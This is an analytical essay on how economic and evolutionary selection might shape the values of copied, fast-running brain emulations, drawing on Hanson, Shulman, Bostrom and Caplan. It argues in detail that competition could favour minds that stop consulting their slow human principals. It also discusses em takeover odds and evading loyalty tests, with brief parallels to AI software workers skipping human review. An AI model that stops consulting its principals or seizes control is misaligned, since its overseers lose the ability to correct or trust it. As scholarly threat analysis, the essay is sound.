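# Selection Pressures on the Values of Accelerated and Emulated Minds

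## What emulated minds are and what the selection argument says

Whole brain emulation is a hypothetical technology for running a particular person's mind as software. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom 2008), a technical report from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, describes scanning one brain in fine detail, building a software model from the scan, and running the model on suitable hardware. The model should then behave in essentially the same way as the original. In *The Age of Em*, the economist Hanson (2016) calls such a model an "em". Nobody has yet made one. Economists and philosophers have written about emulations since the 1990s because people could copy such minds like any other file and run them much faster than a biological brain. Some of these writers expect competition among the copies to change which kinds of mind exist. The winners might be people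 who put up with conditions that most of us would refuse. On a stronger version of the argument, the winners would also have stopped asking ordinary humans what they want.

A simulation reproduces a system's outward results, while an emulation reproduces them through the same internal causal processes. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with a language model trained on one person's diary. The model may write just like the diarist, but if asked about a childhood memory missing from the diary, it will most likely make something up. An emulation would either retrieve the memory or report that there was none. It would carry over the whole person, including their stamina, their need for company and their sense of whom they answer to, and its builders would not have to understand any of these traits. Sandberg and Bostrom suppose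 that a full inventory of the brain's parts, together with the local rules by which those parts change state, would be enough. Hanson argues that because brains remain poorly understood, nobody could usefully redesign an emulation beyond a limited set of tweaks. An employer who wants a different sort of worker would therefore mostly have to choose a different person.

The technology is far from emulating a human being. In October 2026, *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, by Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues, reported on an untrained model of 172,433 neurons, built from the wiring map of one fruit fly. In a simulated body, the model reached 95% of the odour sources, against 18% for a network in which each neuron's partners were shuffled. However, some pathways failed because a wiring map leaves out electrical synapses and ongoing activity. For mice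 and humans, Zanichelli and colleagues find only proof-of-concept work. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a collection of expert forecasts, expresses doubt that human emulations will come soon or at all, and places them, if they do come, in the distant future or after AI that matches people generally.

### Copies, pauses and speed

A running program consists of a stored state and rules for updating it. Anyone who holds the state can save it, load it onto a second machine, pause the updates for a year, or erase it. This is true whether the program computes a payroll or models a person's brain. In Hanson's account, loading an existing em onto blank hardware creates a new em with exactly the same memories and mental habits, and the two then diverge as their experiences differ. He estimates that ems could afford to archive themselves at least every five minutes of their own time.

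*Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman 2010) describes how an employer might use this. Human output varies a lot with tiredness, distraction and boredom, so the employer could save a worker's state at its most productive, load a fresh copy for each short task, then delete the copy and give the hardware to the next one. Shulman thinks this might multiply output severalfold on tasks that take less than an hour or so, but it would mean deleting enormous numbers of short-lived copies. Hanson calls such copies "spurs" and expects them to do most of the work.

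A computer simulates the brain in small steps, so faster hardware gives a faster mind. Hanson expects the cost of running an em to rise roughly in proportion to its speed, from a million times slower than a human to a million times faster. An hour of thinking, as the em experiences it, would then cost about the same at any speed, and a customer in a hurry would have little reason to buy slow thinking. He assumes that ems typically run a thousand times faster than humans. These are guesses about machines that nobody has built, and the thousandfold figure is a round number.

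The speed-up, written *s*, is how many times faster than a biological human a mind runs. Subjective time is time as the fast mind lives it, clock time is time as ordinary humans live it, and

subjective time = *s* × clock time.

At *s* = 1,000, a person who takes an hour to reply keeps the sender waiting for about 42 subjective days. If the message arrives just as the recipient goes to bed, the sender waits about 333 subjective days while the recipient sleeps for eight hours.

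Waits of this length matter most when the fast mind is working for the slow person. A team's principals are the people it works for and answers to, here ordinary humans at ordinary speed. Consultation means stopping to ask the principals and acting on their answer. A team that sends a question and carries on regardless has only informed its principals.

### The argument in steps

Selection is a change in a population that happens because some types in it grow, or get copied, faster than others. No individual has to change its mind for this to occur. Hanson (1994), in *If Uploads Come First*, had already suggested that fast and cheap replication could make the Darwinian evolution of human values a powerful force again. With the traits that concern us here filled in, the reasoning goes like this:

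1. Copies differ in how well they bear isolation, how much they work and how often they consult their principals.
2. Copies inherit these traits from the emulation they come from.
3. The traits affect growth or survival. Lines of copies that work harder, bear isolation better and consult less grow faster or last longer.
4. Nobody stops the process.

The argument's conclusion is that, given enough time, most of the population will descend from copies that worked hard, tolerated isolation and seldom consulted others, whatever the first emulations or the people who scanned them would have preferred.

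The differences in the first premise would come partly from scanning many people, since fresh copies of one person are identical. Hanson calls all the copies of one original human a clan, and he expects the thousand most productive clans to earn most of the wages, so much of the competition would be between clans with different temperaments. Copies within a clan also diverge through experience, and owners could tamper with them. Shulman imagines altering the software to mimic drugs or neurosurgery. Most such experiments would leave the emulation impaired or mentally ill, but a few might produce a better worker.

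Emulations would inherit traits far more exactly than biological offspring do. A child gets half of each parent's genes and has to learn its own habits, while a copy would get everything, including whatever the original learned last week. But copies would keep changing as they lived, and their values could drift. Shulman suggests that this could be prevented in a superorganism, a group of related emulations whose members will sacrifice themselves for its shared aims. Members could agree to be deleted after a limited time, before their values drifted, so that a successful temperament could stay the same over any number of copies.

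Small differences in growth are enough for selection if they persist. Suppose, purely for illustration, that two lines of copies start equal in number, and in every round of copying the line that consults makes 95 copies for each 100 its rival makes. After 50 rounds the consulting line is about 7% of the total, even though no copy has been fired or deleted for consulting. Shulman considers a harsher case, a perfectly competitive market in which wages have fallen to the cost of hardware and the other necessities of running. There, even a modest edge in productivity could let one line outbid the others for computing power, and the losers could no longer afford to run.

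 Whether consultation costs a line of copies that much, or a tenth of it, or pays for itself, is a question of fact.

The argument depends heavily on nobody stopping the process. Governments could ration copying, though Hanson thinks this would take strong global coordination and a degree of surveillance that is hard to manage. Shulman expects rivalry between countries to erode such rules unless the world has what Bostrom calls a singleton, a single decision-making power at the top level. The process could also stall for lack of demand. Hanson's ems mostly come into existence to fill jobs, and an employer who wants to be consulted will not order more copies of a worker who acts without asking.

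### Hard work, isolation and consultation

The conclusion combines the claims that selection favors hard work, that it favors tolerance of isolation, and that it disfavors consulting humans. Each claim needs its own support, and the founding texts mainly argue for the first.

If a copy's hardware costs the same to rent whether the copy is working or at leisure, then a copy that works twelve hours a day produces 50% more for the same rent than one that works eight. Hanson expects ems on near-subsistence wages to be workaholics, perhaps working twelve hours a day, and in his 1994 article he predicted that most uploads would value life even when it is hard or short. Shulman's superorganisms also win by being more productive, which they achieve through their willingness to accept deletion.

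The claim that selection would favour tolerance of isolation has much weaker support. Teams in Hanson's mass-labour markets begin together, end or retire together and mostly socialise among themselves, and the traits he expects in productive ems include being married, extraverted and agreeable. An em running at a thousand times human speed has lost ordinary company with humans, but it may have plenty of colleagues at its own speed. Hanson's early article treated this estrangement as a matter of comfort. In a passage quoted in *Pattern Identity*, a text on the theories behind uploading, many uploads avoid alienation by living among tiny, familiar-looking trees and houses under an artificial sun that rises 260 times a day. Hanson's book comes closest to real isolation with the very fast individual or small team that might spend a subjective lifetime building a single software system. The claim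 therefore looks more plausible for a small group running much faster than everybody else than for a crowded city of ems.

The idea that selection would work against consulting humans is largely an extension of what Hanson and Shulman wrote. Hanson puts humans on the margins of em society, where they earn no wages and live rather like retirees, with the ems' gratitude but not their respect. He is claiming that humans would matter little to the economy, which does not imply that ems who consult humans would lose out to ems who don't. Neither Hanson's chapter-by-chapter summary of his book nor Shulman's paper argues that they would. The reasoning behind the extension is that a fast team that waits for slow people gives up working time that a rival can use.

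Some of Hanson's predictions even point the other way. He thinks competition favours conscientious and agreeable workers, and that clans would build reputations so that firms could trust them. Workers like that presumably check with whoever hired them. But their employer may well be another em, who answers in seconds, and a habit of consulting a fast boss is no evidence of patience with a slow one.

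A team that sends a question and pauses until the answer arrives experiences no wait, however long the answer takes, so it needs no unusual tolerance for isolation. It still loses clock time, while a rival that keeps running does not. Pausing therefore removes much of the selection for tolerance of isolation but almost none of the selection against consultation. A taste for long hours also does not determine whether a mind consults, since one that works tirelessly and alone might still refer every serious decision to its principals.

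There are no emulations to observe, so all the evidence is indirect. Economic and evolutionary theory can show what follows from the premises and how large a growth penalty would have to be to matter, but not how large it actually is. Experiments can measure behaviour, such as that of isolated crews or competing AI models, but usually on a small scale and for a short time. The records of organisations, such as firms that consult their workers and democracies that consult their voters, cover decades of real competition. But everyone in them lives at the same speed, so the delays are mild compared with a wait of 42 subjective days. AI companies come closest to the situation in the argument, because they already run software workers that they can copy and that must sometimes wait for a human reviewer while competitors continue. But those workers are not copies of any particular person, and a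 company's decision to cut a review short may reflect its managers' values more than anything about the software.

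## Economic theory of a society of emulated workers

Hanson assumes that emulations are cheap to make and that markets are competitive and lightly regulated, then uses ordinary economics to work out what society would follow. In a passage of *The Age of Em* that appears on Econlib, he says he looks for what is likely "if no special effort is made to avoid it". In the book's introduction he calls his conclusions "educated and often weak guesses". He chose some numbers because they seemed likely and others because they were simple to work with.

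### From cheap copies to low wages

Hanson's 1994 article already works through this mechanism, using the example of a contract lawyer who has become an upload, his word for an em at the time. Somebody offers to pay for a copy of her, which would start without her possessions, her spouse or her job. She doesn't care whether there are more people like herself, so she asks whether the copy's life would be worth living, and that depends on whether its wages would cover some minimum standard of living. If wages are well above the minimum, the copy could even borrow the price of its own brain and body and repay the loan out of its earnings.

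So she agrees, and the same reasoning applies to the next copy. She and others like her keep agreeing until the pay for contract law falls to about the lowest that any capable lawyer among them will accept. There are now more lawyers than ever, a large fraction of them copies of one woman, but many of the old lawyers lose their jobs.

Wages would fall even if most uploads found this line of thought repellent. Hanson's argument requires only that a few accept it, as long as there are too many of them to conspire to keep pay up. Wages would fall in other trades too. Wherever pay exceeds an upload's minimum by more than the cost of learning the trade, a lender can profit by financing copies to learn it. This is why blue-collar and white-collar ems earn about the same in the book.

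By the time firms have scanned about 1,000 competing workers and found 1,000 useful tweaks to their minds, Hanson expects almost all wages to lie within roughly a factor of four of the cost of renting the hardware and its utilities. If that cost were a dollar an hour, almost no worker would earn more than about four dollars. Most humans before the industrial era also lived near subsistence. An em on this wage need not be hungry, cold or ill, because it can live in a pleasant virtual world, but it must work at least half its waking hours to pay for the hardware and utilities it runs on.

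Wages stop falling when no capable upload thinks copies are worth making at that pay, or when a further cut would reduce productivity so much that workers couldn't cover even their reduced costs. Hanson expects wages to reach the second limit because the population's values would change. As pay falls, only lineages that still consider life worthwhile at that pay keep copying, until most of the population shares the values of the few who were most willing at the start. Lenders would speed this up by seeking out capable people with "extreme and pliable values", who are the most likely to repay.

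An upload that copied itself for company would become numerous for a while and then run short of money, while one that was reluctant to copy itself would own a shrinking share of total wealth. Over many generations, Hanson expects the surviving lines to be those that get the best long-term return on copies, skills and leisure. Selection would preserve rest that makes workers better but eliminate frills.

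### Why about a thousand clans, and what they are like

The second-best lawyer in a town has clients because the best one has only so many hours in a week. Copying removes that limit. It also makes training cheap per worker, because one em can learn a job and any number of copies can then start work already knowing it. Hanson compares this to software, which costs a lot to develop and little to reproduce. He therefore expects the 1,000 most productive clans, each consisting of copies of one person, to take most of the wages. Everybody would know each of these clans by a single name, such as "John", and they would discriminate against the rarer clans. Each clan would be legally liable for what its members do, so it would police them to protect its reputation.

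In *Variations*, a chapter on how the em era might change over time, Hanson expects the leading clans' share to rise slowly as employers learn which clan is best at which job. He doesn't expect one clan to take everything, because members of a large clan think alike, which is a handicap in creative work, and he expects work teams to mix different thinking styles.

A thousand people out of eight billion is one in eight million, so Hanson compares the winners to Olympic gold medallists, billionaires and heads of state. Because such people are more productive, he expects ems to be smart, gritty, conscientious, mindful, religious, married, calm and good at getting up in the morning, and to work long hours. Their most unfamiliar trait is that they are comfortable with spurs, the short-lived copies. Using a spur cuts costs by a factor of two or three, although whatever it learns on the job is lost.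 An em who is used to spurs sees a spur's ending as a question of whether it wants to remember the afternoon, not whether it should die. In 1994 Hanson compared such an ending to forgetting a party because you were too drunk.

Hanson gives two reasons to expect emulated workers to be religious. He thinks religious people are more productive, so employers would copy more of them. He also thinks poverty makes any population more like traditional farmers, who valued order, hierarchy, religion and hard work more than rich people do now. This second effect doesn't require selection, because the same people would change as they became poorer.

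The list of traits depends on much stronger assumptions than the wage argument, which requires little more than cheap copying and a few willing people. The list assumes that what is true of productive people in general is also true of the best one in eight million. But being married, for example, may help an employer predict how well an ordinary applicant will perform and be no help in judging a finalist for a job that a billion copies will fill.

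### The present as an unusual time

Hanson thinks his predictions seem strange largely because the present is unusual. He calls our age a "dreamtime", a short period in which wealth has grown faster than population and people can keep habits that leave them with fewer descendants. His main evidence is that richer people tended to have more children in farming societies but now have fewer. This period can last a while because human generations are long. Ems can copy themselves as fast as factories produce hardware, so selection would reshape their values much sooner.

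He also argues that half-hearted attempts to prevent this would make things worse. If a government limits reproduction but some people can dodge the limit, the next generation will contain more people who are good at dodging. If a government shares out the right to reproduce according to political power, it selects for people who are good at getting power. He therefore thinks any rationing of copies would have to be worldwide.

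This explains why Hanson treats low wages as the normal condition to which minds return. It gives much less support to any particular list of traits. Poor farming societies all lived near subsistence, yet they had very different religions, family structures and attitudes to authority.

### Speed, and why it adds little to growth

It would be natural to suppose that an economy whose workers think a thousand times faster must grow a thousand times faster. Hanson denies this, and the reason follows from his assumption that a mind's hardware cost is proportional to its speed. Let *H* be the amount of hardware available, measured by how many human-speed ems it could run. Then

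number of ems = *H* / *s*

work done per hour of clock time = (*H* / *s*) × *s* = *H*.

Hardware that could run a thousand ems at human speed could instead run one em at a thousand times human speed, and either way the owner gets a thousand hours of thinking every hour. Doubling every em's speed would therefore require doubling the hardware or halving the population.

Hanson expects the em economy to double every month or so, mainly because factories could make workers as quickly as they make machines, rather than because ems would think faster. In our economy, factories can make machines much faster than people can raise workers, and a second lathe is of little use to a machinist who is already busy with the first. Hanson bases his doubling time partly on how long a factory would take to reproduce itself. One of his examples, which also appears on Econlib, is a 3D printer that can print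 about half of its own parts in three days. If the other half took ten times as long, the printer would need about five weeks to copy itself. A faster engineer would not shorten the time the plastic takes to set.

The argument depends on growth coming mostly from making more of everything, as Hanson expects. If growth depended mainly on discoveries, and each discovery required a long chain of thought that many minds couldn't divide among themselves, speed would matter much more.

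On his blog, Overcoming Bias, Hanson also says that projects racing against competitors would be tempted to use faster ems, and that a faster mind can out-think the other side in a negotiation. These gains come at another party's expense, and *The Age of Em* lists "overly fast ems" among the likely market failures.

The typical em's speed would depend on whom it has to talk to. The first ems would run near human speed, because most of their colleagues would be human and the machinery would suit human reactions. Later, Hanson expects a common speed within a factor of four of a thousand times human speed. At exactly a thousand, he says, ems can meet comfortably in virtual reality only if they are within 15 kilometres of each other. Light takes about a ten-thousandth of a second to make that round trip, which feels to such an em like a tenth of a second, about as long as a human reaction. Typical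 speeds might therefore fall again as em cities spread out.

Ems who talk often need similar speeds, so Hanson expects speeds to cluster into classes roughly eight times apart. Each class would have its own culture, and faster classes would have higher status. Managers and programmers would run fast. A single very fast em might fill the top thousand management jobs in a large organisation, because this would remove the need for meetings among those managers. Ems would run faster during leisure than at work, so a worker could take a holiday and return to work almost at once.

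In this scheme, the ems at each level of a firm run faster than the ems they manage. Ordinary humans might own much of the firm, but they would be slower than anyone else with a claim on it.

### What Hanson says about isolation and about humans

His remarks on isolation are scattered. In the 1994 article he warns that an upload without some sort of connection to the world "would likely go crazy or attempt suicide", though he thinks crude fingers and eyes or ears might be enough to make life worth living. In the book, he says that teams keep to themselves because this reduces variation in their productivity. His list of typical em qualities includes "socially-connected", and neither that list nor his list of productive traits mentions a liking for solitude.

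Hanson's lone software developers might need a hermit's temperament. He writes on the blog that it would be especially tempting to have a single very fast em write every part of a large and intricate piece of software. At 100,000 times human speed, a fifty-year career takes about four and a half hours, so a customer could miss most of it during a long meeting. Hanson doesn't say in these passages what sort of person could bear this, but he mentions that an employer with a depressed or lovesick em might simply go back to an archived version from before the trouble started. If that also worked for loneliness, the employer could keep using the same sociable person instead of looking for a hermit.

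Hanson predicts on the blog that ems who often talk to humans would run near human speed. A slower em can temporarily move to faster hardware to talk with a faster one, but a biological human can't, so the em has to slow down. A passage from *The Age of Em* that Caplan quotes in *Hanson's Predictions*, a post on the site Bet On It, says that humans can phone and email ems, or meet them in virtual reality, but only at ordinary human speed. They can watch recordings of selected fast events but "not participate in them".

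In these passages, Hanson treats talk between humans and ems as a service that some ems would specialise in, much as a company has a department that answers letters. Those specialists could do their job well even if the ems who made decisions never read what humans had told them. The passages leave open whether a fast team that had to wait for a human's approval would lose business to one that didn't.

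This is in some tension with his own advice. In 1994 he thought the best way to keep the peace was to let uploads live and work among ordinary people, since segregated groups are the ones that go to war. In the book he still recommends mixing em and human institutions. But in both texts he also expects ems to settle in communities that run far faster than any human can follow.

### Would other AI arrive first?

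Hanson's scenario requires emulations to arrive well before other human-level AI. His case for this rests on an informal survey of AI researchers with at least 20 years in the field, which he describes in a talk. He asked how far the field had come in that time, and they typically said 5 to 10% of the way to human abilities, with no sign of acceleration. At that rate, the whole distance would take two to four centuries. In a post on Overcoming Bias, he allows that a fast em economy would speed up AI research too. If ems arrived halfway through a three-century wait, about ten doublings of the economy would remain, which would take ten months at one doubling a month. Ems running at a thousand times human speed would experience that as more than 800 years.

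People doubted the estimate from the start. *The coming AI phase change*, a blog post from August 2016, contrasts it with polls of experts whose median guess for human-level AI fell in the 2040s. A commenter on an Econlib post objected on grounds of cost, asking why anyone would emulate the best taxi driver in the world to run a driverless car when a program with no feelings would do the job without being paid the minimum wage.

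Ten years on, the prediction that emulation would come first looks wrong, since AI companies already run software workers and human emulation is still remote. The wage argument needs only workers that are cheap to copy, so the order doesn't affect it. But the trait predictions depend on workers having begun as people, and there is no reason to expect a program that didn't start as a person to be married or religious.

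### Caplan's objection

Bryan Caplan, an economist and a colleague of Hanson's, accepts emulation for the sake of argument but disputes what Hanson infers from cheap copying about the kind of person who would be copied. In his June 2016 review, he asked why employers who can pick anybody wouldn't pick the most "robot-like" humans, humble workaholics with hardly any personal life who serve without complaint. Ems like that would have little use for clans, romance or politics. In a later post he wrote that the whole analysis "hinges on which people get emulated". He judged that if he was right about this, at least 90% of the book's details were wrong.

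Caplan went further and expected ems to be slaves. Moral and legal barriers aside, he argued on Econlib in July 2016, the only selfish reason not to treat workers as slaves is that an employer doesn't know what they are capable of. An em's owner could find out by making a few dozen copies, giving them life-or-death incentives, and seeing what they achieve. The owner could then hold every other copy to that standard on pain of torture. Docile people would be the best to copy because they would save owners the expense of frightening them. In another post, he pointed out that slave owners used to send rebellious slaves to "breakers" for the same reason.

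In his reply, *Caplan on Age of Em*, Hanson agreed that ems may be somewhat more submissive than we are and work longer hours. But he pointed out that men in the United States, France and Germany worked an average of 68 to 75 hours a week between about 1820 and 1850, and we still understand them well enough by analogy with ourselves. He also said that threats of pain seem to work only for the most routine physical labour, and that nobody gets the best out of the few hundred most productive people in the world by torturing them. The book adds that owning ems would bring little profit, because their wages would barely exceed their upkeep. After reading up on the economics of slavery, Hanson reported in *Caplan Debate Status* that he could find no rationale there for ems being so docile as to lack human-like personalities. Hansen (2016), in *Robin Hanson on Slavery*, objected that some statements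 in Hanson's summary of that literature were wrong and others contestable.

Hanson argues well against the claim that ems would be slaves, but less well against the claim that they would be docile. If an em's wage barely covers its hardware, an owner gains almost nothing by withholding it. But an employer paying free ems the same wage would still prefer ones who don't argue, and could select them as easily as an owner could. Hanson himself expects the most successful ems to be agreeable, and to flatter their bosses more and criticise them less than people do now. In *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, he says that how docile ems are doesn't matter much for most of *The Age of Em*.

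Whether fast minds would keep answering to slow ones depends heavily on how docile they are. A docile em with a human owner would presumably stop and ask when told to. Caplan thinks humans would therefore stay in charge, just as chief executives control firms whose details they have no time to follow. In the comments under the review, Hanson asked in reply how much control stockholders have over public firms today. Neither comparison covers an owner who thinks a thousand times more slowly than the staff.

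Caplan thought people should be frightened of ems if they were as human as Hanson says. Assuming each generation of ems had a 0.5% chance of seizing humanity's property, he put the chance over one human year at around 40%. That figure requires about a hundred generations, or one every ten subjective years for ems running at a thousand times human speed. With 25-year generations, the chance is still about 18%. Hanson said he had offered only "a reasonable hope" that humans would live like retirees, and that he could say little about what would happen after the year or two his em era lasts. The two debated the book in public that October. In a comment on Econlib, Hanson corrected the claim that he saw a 30% chance of ems exterminating mankind within a year, saying he had meant at most 30%.

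Both assume that employers can get the temperament they want. The rarer that temperament is, the more ability employers must give up to get it. Suppose employers choose 1,000 people from eight billion, and that willingness to be copied for bare upkeep is unrelated to ability. If one person in ten is willing, employers can choose the ablest 1,000 of 800 million candidates, or one in 800,000. If only one in a million is willing, they must choose 1,000 of 8,000, or one in eight.

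Willingness may well be common. Some people wouldn't think of a copy as themselves and would sign without much thought about its pay. Hanson suspected in 1994 that ordinary human values were varied enough to meet the demand without drugs or torture. If so, low wages wouldn't require fanatics, and the first ems could be fairly ordinary in everything except talent. The same reasoning applies to whether ems check with others before acting. If plenty of able people would check first and plenty of others wouldn't, employers could have either kind with almost no loss of ability, and the ems' behavior would depend on whom employers chose to copy.

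## Evolutionary arguments about which values would survive

Hanson thinks most ems would find it good to be an em, even on subsistence wages. Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, is less sure that competition would leave anybody with a life worth living. He thinks the fact that evolution has produced things we value so far is weak evidence that it will keep doing so. Even if life had died out early on 99.9% of the planets where it began, all observers would be on the planets where it had gone well. He says we have no strong reason to think that bad outcomes are the default, or that they aren't.

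### Bostrom's two scenarios

In the first scenario, people upload themselves and make many copies, and neuroscientists learn to isolate parts of a mind, which Bostrom calls modules, and connect them to parts of other minds. Modules built to a common standard work together better, so competition pushes everyone towards the standard. An upload that needs its accounts done rents an arithmetic module instead of maintaining its own arithmetic ability. Later it pays a certified "executive module" to inspect its goals and manage its affairs. Uploads that prefer to do these things themselves are less efficient, so they dwindle. The result could be a rich and intricate society in which nobody is conscious. Bostrom objects to this outcome because nobody would be left to benefit from the wealth. He doesn't object to machines replacing biological people, since he sees no fundamental moral difference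 between a mind on neurons and one on silicon.

This scenario requires that minds can be divided into useful parts. Bostrom concedes that a mathematics module may have to be tailored to a particular language module, in which case a unit about the size of a human mind might remain the most efficient. Hanson assumes that nobody will be able to reorganise ems much, which rules out the scenario for the period his book describes.

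The second scenario, which Bostrom calls "All-Work-And-No-Fun", doesn't require such technology. The workers stay conscious, but they succeed through intense, repetitive drudgery. Humour, love, games and friendship become rare because a taste for them no longer helps anyone multiply. That taste helped our ancestors, but Bostrom sees no guarantee that it will help uploads.

Perhaps play would survive as a display, as the peacock's tail does. An extravagant display is hard to fake, so it is reliable evidence about whoever produces it. Bostrom doubts that this would preserve much, because many displays in nature exist to attract mates, and uploads reproduce by copying. An auditing firm could also inspect a mind directly and certify its qualities more efficiently than any display could. Bostrom doesn't discuss consultation, but such auditing would help minds that consult. If an auditor could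 certify that a worker will ask before it acts, principals who want such a worker could find one without relying on unverified claims.

### Extinction or a shrinking share

Bostrom distinguishes two meanings of "outcompeted". The losing type may run out of resources and disappear, or it may survive, perhaps in undiminished numbers, while its share of the population and of the world's wealth keeps falling.

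A group of minds can grow in number while its share of the population shrinks. Suppose the number of minds who consult their principals grows by 4% a year, the number who don't grows by 5%, and the two groups start out equal in size. After a century there are about fifty times as many consulting minds as before, but their share of the total has fallen from half to 28%.

Bostrom thinks the outcome would be a disaster even if the slower type survived, because the faster type would take space, sunlight and matter that the slower type would have put to better use. He also doubts that a shrinking minority could keep its property indefinitely, since a powerful majority might steal it or lobby governments to change the rules. Strict enforcement of property rights would limit the loss to resources that nobody owned at the start.

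People served by minds that consult them are much better off if those minds become a smaller share of the population than if they go extinct. Their own teams still ask them what they want, and there may be more such teams than ever. But these people lose influence wherever it depends on relative size, as in elections, auctions for scarce hardware and wars.

### Why Bostrom turns to a singleton

One response would be to stop unwanted types of mind from arising. Bostrom thinks accidental copying errors are easier to prevent than other changes, because an upload's owner can check a copy against the original before running it. Values can also change when someone combines modules or enhances a mind, or when a mind grows up or meets a new idea. Preventing all of these changes would require a static society that forbids experiments. In a footnote, Bostrom suggests a partial remedy, which is to give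 a trusted copy of oneself the authority to undo a change that went wrong.

Even perfect copying would not prevent selection against leisure if the founding population included people willing to give it up. Bostrom takes it as certain that some people alive now would upload, copy themselves as often as they could and happily sacrifice leisure to do it. He sees no way to exclude them beforehand that is both practical and ethical, so he treats prevention as only a supplementary measure.

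His alternative is to change what competition rewards. Laws and institutions already affect which people and organisations flourish, so he doesn't see this as propping up the unfit. A ban on outsourcing would be costly, because outsourcing is the most efficient way to do many jobs. A tax on it, with a subsidy for minds that keep their full range of interests, would confine it to the jobs where it is most valuable. A government could similarly tax firms whose fast teams act without consultation.

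Bostrom gives three reasons why, without government help, it might not be enough for people who value enjoyable lives to pay for them privately. Thieves may take the payers' property, and the payers' values may change over time. The third reason is a free-rider problem. A million people may all want minds with enjoyable lives to exist in the far future, but each knows that one contribution makes no visible difference, so nobody contributes.

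Any such tax reduces output. A country that imposes it alone grows more slowly than its neighbours, and selection between countries then undoes the tax's effect within that country. Governments that foresee this may drop the tax before they fall behind. Bostrom concludes that only a singleton could sustain such a policy, because it would have no outside rivals. It could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship, a stable alliance, or even a shared moral code that includes its own enforcement. He warns that creating one might also make an oppressive regime global and permanent.

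The conclusion is too strong if the concern is extinction. A country that can defend its borders could keep its tax, accept a shrinking share of the world economy and survive. Bostrom's case against settling for this rests on the lost opportunity, which matters enormously to somebody who wants as much good in the universe as possible, but less to people who mainly want to keep control of the minds that work for them. Bostrom also makes an exception for policies that raise total productivity. If consulting the principals prevented enough expensive mistakes, a country that required it would increase its share of the world economy.

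### Shulman's superorganisms

Shulman takes up the competition that worried Bostrom and argues that superorganisms, groups of emulations whose members accept deletion, would win it. If a job is too long for one rested copy, a copy can learn the background and save its state again, and new copies made from that state can each do part of the job. Emulations that cared about their own survival would try to escape this arrangement. Shulman made the same argument about artificial intelligence in an Oxford talk in January 2010, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*.

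Shulman suspects that working only at one's peak would raise output just once. He expects more from experiments in training. An owner could teach thousands or millions of copies by different methods, test them, use the best as the template for the next round, and delete the rest. These gains accumulate, and when a method works only because of one person's quirks, they stay with that person's copies, which widens their lead over other clans.

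Shulman thinks that people willing to live like this already exist. Many who have considered the question agree with the philosopher Derek Parfit that psychological continuity matters more than being the same individual. In a survey of philosophers he cites, more than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives when a machine destroys their body and builds a functionally identical one elsewhere. Slightly fewer thought the person dies. Others might accept deletion for a cause, as a soldier accepts death, if another copy could take up their commitments.

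The same techniques would let an owner check loyalty. The owner can put some copies through psychological tests and staged situations, monitor their software directly, and employ only copies made from a state that passed. In his book, Hanson expects ems to agree to occasional simulations that they can't tell from reality, so that an em in an unusual situation will suspect a test and be especially loyal. This suspicion would make ems safer in a crisis, but it would also make the tests less informative, because a copy that suspects a test may behave better than one that doesn't.

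A government could forbid all this. Shulman replies that other governments might not, and that with economies doubling every few weeks, the countries that forbade it would soon fall behind. As an illustration, if two countries start with equal output, and one economy doubles every 30 days and the other every 33, the slower country will have 32% of their combined output after one year and 9% after three. Shulman expects countries that fall behind to abandon their rules or come under the influence of the leader, which might be able to disarm them.

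Superorganisms would be more dangerous opponents in war. Shulman imagines a surprise attack that destroys the enemy but provokes retaliation that kills 90% of the attackers. Self-interested individuals would each face a 90% chance of death. A superorganism would treat the loss like the ordinary deletion of copies and use captured resources to replace its lost members, so the threat of retaliation would barely deter it.

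### What a saved state preserves

Returning emulations to a saved state selects for willingness to be deleted but has little effect on almost any other value. If the original believed, when her state was saved, that she should never make an important decision without asking her client, every copy will start out believing the same. Shulman points out that identical copies could staff a police force that upholds a liberal democratic constitution or one that serves a permanent tyranny. He therefore recommends choosing, testing and cultivating the first emulations with great care.

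Reversion could also help with competition between countries. Shulman describes inspection teams made up of copies from two governments that distrust each other. Members would watch the same sensory feeds, and any of them could raise the alarm. They would send only short public messages, and regular reversion would stop them from carrying away secrets. Each government could then hold the other to a treaty. Shulman has dangerous technologies in mind, but a treaty could also require fast teams to consult, a rule that neither country might dare to keep alone. He thinks such arrangements could amount to a singleton if extended to enough powers.

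Reversion also weakens the case that selection would favour tolerance of isolation. Over a clock year, a mind running a thousand times faster than a human might well lose its attachment to ordinary people. But if it were reverted every evening to a state saved just after a meeting with its principals, no copy would be more than a day past that meeting. This follows from Shulman's mechanism, though he doesn't say so.

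Running at a thousand times human speed makes consulting humans awkward. A copy that runs for one subjective hour exists for 3.6 seconds of clock time, too short for a human to answer a question. Its owner would have to pause it until the answer came, or give the answer to a fresh copy with a note explaining the question. Even perfectly preserved copies would consult humans only if the organisation around them was prepared to wait.

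Freezing values also does not stop competition between groups that froze different ones. Exact copying prevents drift within a line, but it preserves the differences between lines, which makes selection between them more reliable. A frozen habit of consulting would be safe from this selection if nearly every line started with it, if it put a line at very little disadvantage, or if someone kept rivals out.

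*AGI and Lock-in* (2023) discusses at length how an institution could preserve its goals, mostly using newly designed AI systems, which the report expects to come before emulations. The institution could store its goals in the form of minds and start a fresh copy whenever a hard case arose. Other systems could consult this central judge when they were unsure. A supervisor would then need to check only that a system has a decent idea of what the judge would say and wants to act on it, which may be easier than verifying that the system has absorbed a complicated set of values. According to the report, it is more likely than not that such an institution could practically eliminate drift from within. This assumes that the institution has no serious military or economic rivals and so can use slow and expensive safeguards. The report also acknowledges that frequently resetting human minds would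 raise severe ethical problems.

If the stored judge were a copy of the principals, a fast team could consult it without waiting. But the living principals might change their minds in the meantime, leaving the team following their old views.

### Hanson's reply

In his blog reply to Shulman, *Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson accepts that copies of one intensely trained em would agree on values more easily and could coordinate a bit better as a result, but he denies that this would lead to enormous superorganisms.

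His general argument is that values tend to be more unified in small systems than in large ones, for example within a brain than within a family or species, and within a firm than within a nation. Parts of a large system adapt to different circumstances, and he doubts that a mind's values can be separated from the rest of it and held fixed while everything else changes. Finding and removing differences in values might take a lot of resources, and it isn't clear how much this would achieve, since even people with identical values can coordinate badly.

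He also objects that reverting everyone to one saved state throws away what the copies have learned. If one copy spends a year on tax law and another on bridge design, there may be no way to merge them into a single mind that knows both. An em chosen as the best average performer could be much worse at each job than a specialist.

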